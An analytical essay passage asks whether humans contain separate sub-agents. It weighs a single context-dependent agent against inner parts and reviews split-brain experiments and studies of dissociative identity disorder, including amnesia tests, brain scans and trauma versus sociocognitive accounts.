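Suppose a slice of cake scores 8 for taste and −6 for health. In the bakery, a dieter gives taste a weight of 0.7 and health 0.3, so the cake is worth 5.6 − 1.8 = 3.8 and she buys it. After a conversation about her sister's wedding, she gives taste 0.3 and health 0.7, so the cake is worth 2.4 − 4.2 = −1.8 and she refuses it. Only the weights have changed, though an observer might conclude that a different part had taken charge.

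The two models make different predictions about some situations:

| Situation | Separate sub-agents | One agent with context-dependent preferences |
|---|---|---|
| She learns something while calm and needs it when she is ashamed | The part that is active in shame may have to learn it separately | She can use it once something reminds her |
| Someone directs her attention to another aspect of the same choice | A different part may take over, but each part keeps its goal | Her preferences shift in proportion to the change in attention |
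| The usual way to satisfy one desire stops working while she is busy with another | The neglected part may find a new way by itself | She looks for a new way only when that desire matters to her again |
| She makes a rule that suits both desires | The rule can last because each part still benefits | The rule lasts while the reasons for it come to mind |

The information test is probably the easiest to carry out. Suppose a woman who binges when she is ashamed learns, on a calm morning, that her favourite bakery has started using an ingredient that makes her ill. That evening she is ashamed and wants to binge on the bakery's cake. If she eats it, she may only have forgotten about the ingredient, since people often find it hard to recall in one mood what they learned in another. So a researcher should remind her. If the reminder stops her at once, the urge responds to the same information as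 the rest of her. If she keeps eating, the cause could still be a habit. A sub-agent would have to ignore the reminder, learn from its own bad experiences, and then find another way to get relief.

That last step matters because inflexible behaviour isn't evidence of an agent. Byrnes's smoker, who unpacks a whole bag to reach a cigarette, seems to be better evidence, because he would probably reject the plan if he thought about it. But he uses his ordinary knowledge of where the cigarettes are, and people can carry out many familiar plans without thinking about themselves.

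The evidence so far fits the single agent better. In food-choice experiments, successful dieters gave more weight to health within one measure of value, much as in the formula above. The devaluation experiments show habits that lack flexibility, and hunger in mice seems to rely on shared memories. But none of these experiments tested the parts that people report in therapy, such as an exile or a firefighter, so they are only indirect evidence about those parts.

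The single-agent model has a weakness too, because it can explain any choice after the fact if "context" can include anything, such as a passing mood or a half-remembered insult. Its supporters should therefore say in advance which contexts matter and how, just as supporters of sub-agents should say how many parts a person has and what each one wants. Researchers could then compare how well the two descriptions predict her next few hundred choices, penalizing longer descriptions. The comparison could justify including the anxious part if that part predicted what she would do at an unfamiliar kind of party better than her mood, her memories and the other guests did.

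## Split brains and dissociative identities

Two unusual conditions offer better candidates for sub-agents than ordinary inner parts do. In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, and each half can then guide responses to things the other receives no information about. People with dissociative identity disorder seem to switch between identities that can have different names, preferences and memories.

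### What cutting the corpus callosum does

The corpus callosum is a band of nerve fibres that joins the left and right hemispheres of the brain. It contains about 250 million fibres, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025). Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy when other treatments have failed, though the operation is now rare. Most patients behave normally in everyday life afterwards and say they feel unchanged. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues found that these patients behave very differently when each hemisphere gets different information.

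The experiments rely on how the brain is wired. Each hemisphere first receives visual information from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and it controls the fine movements of the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. If an experimenter flashes a picture on the left too briefly for the eyes to move to it, a split-brain patient typically says he saw nothing, yet his left hand can pick out a matching object. Touch gives similar results. In an example from Fernandez's article, a patient with closed eyes can't name a comb in his left hand but runs it through his hair when asked to use it.

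Gazzaniga describes the best-known experiment in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient two pictures at once, a bird's foot to the left hemisphere and a snowstorm to the right. When the patient had to choose related pictures from a set, his right hand pointed to a chicken, to go with the foot, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, to go with the snow. When they asked him why he had chosen the shovel, he said he needed it to clean out the chicken shed.

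The left hemisphere produced this answer without any information about the snow. Gazzaniga calls the process that produced it the *interpreter*. He thinks it constantly looks for explanations of what a person does and feels, and that it helps explain why people feel unified although their brains consist of many specialised modules. The chicken shed explanation resembles the reasons Johansson's volunteers gave for choosing faces they had actually rejected. The interpreter needn't be an agent, because a process can produce plausible explanations without wanting anything.

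Other experiments suggest that the hemispheres can learn differently. In a study by George Wolford, people guessed whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. It appeared at the top 80% of the time, in random order. People usually look for a pattern, and if they guess "top" on 80% of trials, they are right with probability

$$0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$$

They would do better by always guessing "top", which is right 80% of the time. Gazzaniga reports that the right hemisphere uses this simpler strategy, as rats do, while the left keeps looking for a pattern.

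The hemispheres may even have different ambitions. In 1977 LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Gazzaniga described a teenage patient, P.S., whose right hemisphere could understand questions and spell out answers with letter tiles. When they asked what job he wanted, he said aloud that he would be a draughtsman, but his left hand spelled "automobile race". This was only one answer from one boy, though, and many teenagers would give different answers if asked twice on the same day. P.S. was also unusual, since Gazzaniga came to think that most people's right hemispheres can't handle even rudimentary language.

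### Pinto's case for one conscious agent

The textbook account implies that a split-brain patient should be able to report something on his left only with his left hand, and something on his right only with his right hand or in words. Earlier studies had described this pattern only qualitatively, so nobody could tell whether it was absolute or just a strong tendency (Oxford University Press, 2017).

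Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed that the corpus callosum was completely cut. As expected, the patients couldn't compare pictures on opposite sides of the screen. But they could tell when something had appeared anywhere in view, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand. This was also true when they were highly confident, which Pinto and colleagues took as a sign of conscious perception. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

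de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that a patient was better at matching a picture to another picture when it appeared on the left, and better at matching it to a word when it appeared on the right. We would expect this if each hemisphere is better at a different task. But the hand he used made no difference, so information about the picture from either hemisphere could apparently guide speech or either hand.

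Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, a reply whose authors include Gazzaniga, offer three other explanations:

- *Shared control of the arms.* Either hemisphere can control simple pointing with either hand, so the hemisphere that received the picture may also have moved the "wrong" hand.
- *Deeper connections.* The operation leaves structures beneath the cortex intact, and these may carry crude information about where something is.
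- *Cross-cueing.* One hemisphere may produce a tiny movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect and use as a clue.

Shared control of the hand once misled Gazzaniga himself. He and Alan Kingstone showed the word "bow" to one of a patient's hemispheres and "arrow" to the other. The patient drew a bow and arrow, which suggested that his brain had combined the words. But when they used "sky" and "scraper", he drew a sky above a scraping tool instead of a tall building. The hemispheres had apparently taken turns guiding the hand, so the words were combined only in the drawing.

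The best evidence for cross-cueing comes from a patient called L.B. He could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took steadily longer for larger digits. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Volz and colleagues are therefore right to ask for response times whenever a patient chooses from a short list. Pinto and colleagues hadn't reported these times for their experiments with spoken answers. They had found no significant difference in speed when patients pointed to a location with either hand, but Volz and colleagues reply that the patients had had many years to practise.

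They also have positive evidence that the hemispheres can work separately. In a 1994 study by Steven Luck and his colleagues, split-brain patients searched for a target among other shapes about twice as fast when the shapes were divided evenly between the left and right sides as when they were all on one side. People with intact brains were no faster when the shapes were divided. This supports the idea that each hemisphere searched independently, but many searches in an ordinary brain run in parallel without belonging to different agents.

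In 2020, the two sides wrote a joint review, de Haan and colleagues, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to decide between one conscious agent and two. They also left open more complicated answers, such as two agents that share some of their experiences. Pinto, Villa and colleagues later extended Pinto's argument in *Visual integration across fixation* (2023), where they maintained that automatic processing is split in split-brain patients but conscious processing stays unified.

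### How to look for two choosers

Cross-cueing makes the disagreement very hard to settle from behaviour. Hemispheres acting differently looks like evidence for two agents, but two agents could also act together by cooperating. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to indicate the choice only by imagining an activity, such as playing a particular sport. Researchers would try to decode the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers with no preference among the options would agree on only a quarter of trials.

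They might agree more often just because they had the same habits. If both picked one option 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, they would agree by chance on

$$0.7^2+3\times0.1^2=0.52$$

or 52% of the trials. The researchers would have to check whether the hemispheres agreed more often on the same trial than on trials paired at random. Even a lack of agreement would show only two independent selections. To show two agents in the sense used here, the researchers would also have to change the consequences for one hemisphere and find that its choices adjusted while the other's didn't.

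Most of the debate is about consciousness, which isn't part of the definition of an agent used here. A disconnected right hemisphere could have goals and adapt its behaviour without having experiences of its own. It could also have experiences without being much of an agent, if all it could do was match pictures.

### How few fibres are enough

The newest evidence comes from patients at a German epilepsy centre. One man's surgeon planned to cut the whole corpus callosum, but stopped when an artery became dangerously congested. This left about a centimetre of the *splenium*, the rear end of the corpus callosum, which is usually associated with vision. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared him with three patients whose corpus callosum was completely cut. The researchers expected him to do well only on the visual tasks.

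In one task, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same place on that hand or the matching place on the other hand. In another, the patient had to name an object by feeling it with the left hand.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months from surgery to first test | Correct on the same hand | Correct on the other hand | Objects named with the left hand |
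|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 70 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Completely cut | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Completely cut | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Completely cut | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection on any task, including those involving touch and language. TJ showed the clearest signs of it. She located every touch when she answered with the hand that had been touched, but did no better than guessing when she answered with the other hand. When the experimenter put an object in her left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing.

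Bekir and colleagues interpret these results as supporting the classical account over Pinto's claim that control of action stays unified. That seems right for TJ but less so for NR. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, and guessing would have got about one right. His score just missed statistical significance, but with only five trials, that is weak evidence that he was guessing. He also had no trouble following spoken instructions with his left hand.

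The comparison with BT is also limited because almost six years had passed since his surgery, at least twice as long as for any of the others. Some earlier patients who kept only the splenium showed partial disconnection, including some tested within six months of surgery. A centimetre may therefore be enough to prevent disconnection only after the brain has had time to reorganise, or only if the remaining piece is large enough.

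Santander, Bekir and colleagues found a matching pattern in brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Activity in the two hemispheres stayed widely synchronised in patients with some remaining fibres, and synchrony broke down only in those with none. However, synchrony isn't proof of communication. According to an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after a complete cut, even though the patients' behaviour showed disconnection. Activity in the two hemispheres could rise and fall together because both receive the same input from a shared body and surroundings.

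These studies suggest that information can spread between the hemispheres through a surprisingly narrow channel. This makes it very unlikely that an intact brain, with the whole corpus callosum, contains one agent on each side. The studies measured behaviour and synchrony, so they can't establish the claim in the headline of Fernandez's article that minimal connections can "unify consciousness".

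### Identities and the amnesia between them

Dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, involves at least two distinct personality states, along with memory gaps that go beyond ordinary forgetting. Each *identity*, or alter, is a recurring state with its own sense of self, and often its own name, age and mannerisms. In *inter-identity amnesia*, a person in one identity cannot remember what happened in another. For example, a patient may find herself on a beach with no idea how she got there.

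Dissociative identities look far more like inner people than a disconnected hemisphere does. They can talk, disagree about how to live and refer to one another in the third person. Researchers have directly tested the reported amnesia between identities to see whether each one also has its own memory, with information that the others lack.

Rafaële Huntjens and her colleagues (2003) asked 31 patients with dissociative identity disorder to learn one list of words in one identity and a second list, partly from the same categories, in another. Similar words interfere with each other in memory, so the first list should affect recall of the second only if the two identities' memories interact. The researchers also tested 25 people without the disorder who simply learned both lists, and another 25 whom they told to fake amnesia. Twenty-one patients said that in the second identity they remembered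 nothing of the first learning session. Yet the patients' recall and recognition scores didn't differ from those of the people who simply learned both lists.

In a 2006 study, Huntjens and her colleagues gave 22 patients a multiple-choice test on things they had learned in another identity. The patients did worse than chance. Someone guessing on 20 questions with four options each should get about five right, and has only a 0.3% chance of getting none. Scores well below chance suggest that people have some knowledge of the right answers that leads them to choose wrong ones. Huntjens and her colleagues thought the patients might sincerely believe that they couldn't remember, and so fail to accept correct memories as their own.

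Words on a list may be too dull for identities to keep separate memories of them, so Huntjens, Bruno Verschuere and Richard McNally (2012) tested 11 patients on details of their own lives. Patients had to respond quickly to words on a screen, some of which were personal details that the current identity claimed not to know. Their response times showed that they recognised these details.

An earlier study of nine patients by Eric Eich and colleagues (1997) found more separation between identities. Patients couldn't deliberately recall words they had learned in another identity, and only some indirect tests showed transfer. In one such test, pictures seen in one identity helped patients recognise fragments of the same pictures in another. Overall, the identities seem to share much of what they learn, although patients often can't report it. None of these tests measured memory for severe trauma,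 where the amnesia may be strongest. Patients' experience of not remembering can also be real even if the information is available.

### What the scans found

Reinders, Nijenhuis and Paans, in *One brain, two selves*, scanned the brains of 11 women with dissociative identity disorder. The women listened to two recordings about their own lives, one neutral and one about a trauma. They listened first in an identity that handled everyday life, then in one that remembered the trauma as something that had happened to it. Blood flow differed between the two identities, including in the medial prefrontal cortex. The researchers interpreted this as evidence for at least two states of self-awareness, each with its own access to memories of the trauma.

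*Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the women might have been acting by comparing 11 patients with 18 healthy people who simulated the same two kinds of identity. Ten of the simulators were very prone to fantasy and eight were not. The fantasy-prone group should have come closest to the patients if the disorder were a product of imagination, but neither group reproduced the patients' patterns of blood flow or their changes in heart rate and blood pressure.

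This is good evidence that the patients weren't simply pretending, but the simulators hadn't lived through the patients' traumas or practised switching for years. A comparison group with post-traumatic stress disorder would have made it clearer how much of the difference came from the distress of remembering a trauma. The patients in such studies may also not be typical. *Identity state‐dependent self‐relevance and emotional intensity ratings of words*, a later Dutch study, selected people who had both kinds of identity and could switch between them on request.

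Even a perfect comparison with simulators wouldn't show that the identities are separate agents. Fear changes a person's heart rate and brain activity in ways an actor may be unable to imitate, but fear isn't another agent. Playing a role changes brain activity too. Steven Brown and his colleagues (2019) scanned trained actors as they answered questions as themselves and as Romeo or Juliet. Activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex fell when the actors were in character, but that doesn't show that the characters were separate agents.

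Scans would be more informative if they showed which information each identity could use and what each one learned from. Researchers could also adapt the bakery cake test. A patient would learn in one identity that a food made her ill, and researchers would then see whether she avoided it in another identity that claimed not to know this.

### Trauma or suggestion

On the *trauma account*, severe and repeated abuse in early childhood prevents a child from combining her experiences into one sense of self. She keeps the memories of the abuse separate because she still has to live with the people who hurt her, and the separate states gradually become identities. On the *sociocognitive account*, people learn from therapists, films and books to interpret their troubles as signs of several selves. This doesn't imply that patients are lying, because people can sincerely live out a role they have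 learned.

Most patients report childhood abuse, but memories can be wrong, especially when a therapist has searched for them. The best evidence for the trauma account therefore comes from other sources. Dorothy Lewis and her colleagues (1997) studied 12 murderers with the disorder and found independent evidence of severe abuse in 11 cases, and signs of dissociation in childhood in all 12. Murderers aren't typical patients, and the study had no comparison group of abused murderers without the disorder, but its evidence included childhood medical records, which a later therapist can't have influenced. Eline Vissia and her colleagues (2016) studied 65 women, including patients, simulators and people with post-traumatic stress disorder. The patients weren't especially suggestible or prone to fantasy, contrary to what the sociocognitive account predicts.

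The sociocognitive account better explains why the disorder changes with culture. Steven Jay Lynn and his colleagues (2012) report that patients in India typically fall asleep between identities, as characters with the disorder do in Indian media. In the United States, the average number of identities per patient rose dramatically between the 1970s and the 1990s, as the diagnosis became much more common. Changes in childhood abuse couldn't plausibly have produced these patterns.

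Nicholas Spanos and his colleagues (1985) showed that people need little suggestion to act out a second personality. They asked students to play someone accused of murder and interviewed some of them under hypnosis, using leading questions based on a real case. Most of these students took on a second name, and many then claimed to remember nothing the second personality had said. Because the students knew they were playing a part, the study shows that people know the role, but it doesn't show that patients acquire it in the same way.

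The accounts also explain different things. Trauma could explain why someone has states that she can't fit together, and culture could explain why she experiences them as people with names. Neither explanation requires the identities to be agents. The trauma account helps more to explain why they might persist, but persistence doesn't require agency either, since a memory that someone avoids can persist for decades without being an agent.

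### More than one Active Self

Steven Byrnes combines the two accounts. He thinks a person with the disorder has learned more than one concept of an Active Self, or inner chooser. Most people have one such concept and adjust it to their moods, so "me when I'm angry" is still "me". But if a person's emotions are extremely strong, her angry and frightened states may differ so much that two concepts predict her behaviour better than one.

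This would explain why the disorder often occurs together with borderline personality disorder, which involves intense emotions. It would also explain the influence of culture. If the idea of one self and the idea of several selves both predict a person's experience fairly well, suggestions from a therapist or a film can determine which idea the person adopts. Once someone has two identities, adding more becomes easier, so Byrnes doesn't expect each identity to match one emotion.

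Byrnes's explanation of the amnesia is more speculative. Suppose a woman saw a dog yesterday in one identity and sees it again today in another. The dog may look familiar, because familiarity doesn't depend on who she thinks she is. But her memory of seeing it includes the other identity as the one who saw it. Byrnes proposes that the two self-concepts exclude each other, much as people can't imagine two tunes at once, so the current identity blocks the memory. He compares this to the way an angry person easily remembers past insults but struggles to remember kindnesses.

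The account fits the evidence that information passes between identities more easily than patients can report. It doesn't directly predict scores below chance. Byrnes suggests that a blocked memory produces a feeling of confusion, which the person mistakes for a sign that the answer is wrong, but he is particularly unsure about this. A more direct test would ask patients whether a dog looks familiar and whether they remember themselves seeing it. If the account is right, they should do much better on the first question, and the gap should be larger when a different identity saw the dog than when the same one did.

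Byrnes says he isn't an expert on the disorder, and nobody has tested his proposal. Its advantage is that one can take patients' experiences seriously without assuming an extra agent for each name. It leaves open how much such a self-concept differs from a sub-agent. A person who believes she is someone else may start to act on different goals for long periods, and a self-concept that controlled her planning in this way would function partly as a sub-agent, even if it used the same brain.

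### The two cases against the five criteria

| Criterion | Disconnected right hemisphere | Dissociative identity |
|---|---|---|
| Its own goal | Partly. P.S. gave different answers about his career, but few patients can answer such questions | Yes, as patients describe and act on them. They may still be one person's goals in different states |
| Its own information | Yes. It can have details of a picture or object that the patient can't name | Partly. Patients report amnesia, but tests often find shared knowledge |
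| Flexibility when consequences change | Probably. It seems to learn its own strategy for guessing, but nobody has devalued a reward for one hemisphere alone | Yes, but with skills and knowledge that the whole person shares |
| Persistence over time | Yes. The separation can last for decades, though patients learn to compensate | Often, but the number and character of identities can change |
| Separability by damage or stimulation | Yes. Surgery separates it from the other hemisphere | Not shown. No known injury removes one identity and spares the rest |

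The disconnected right hemisphere comes closer to being a sub-agent than anything else in the human evidence, but its skills vary greatly between patients, and it shares a body and many deep brain structures with the left hemisphere. Patients don't usually describe a second person. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that when one hand reaches for clothes the patient doesn't want, he sees the hand as misbehaving and doesn't report another personality taking control. But the left hemisphere produces these reports, so they are weak evidence about the right one.

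None of this means that everyone starts with two agents. Cutting a flatworm in half may produce two worms, but there was only one before. Most inner conflicts also aren't between the left and right hemispheres. Cutting the dieter's corpus callosum wouldn't put her craving on one side and her restraint on the other. Hunger hormones would still reach both hemispheres, and each would have learned about both cake and dieting.

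Dissociative identities are a more relevant comparison because they can differ in what they want, with one wanting to eat and another to fast. They show that a person can sincerely experience several selves, and act as if she had them, while much of her memory remains shared. The dieter has no amnesia and remembers the binge when she counts calories the next morning, so there is even less reason to think that her firefighter and manager hold separate information than there is for dissociative identities.
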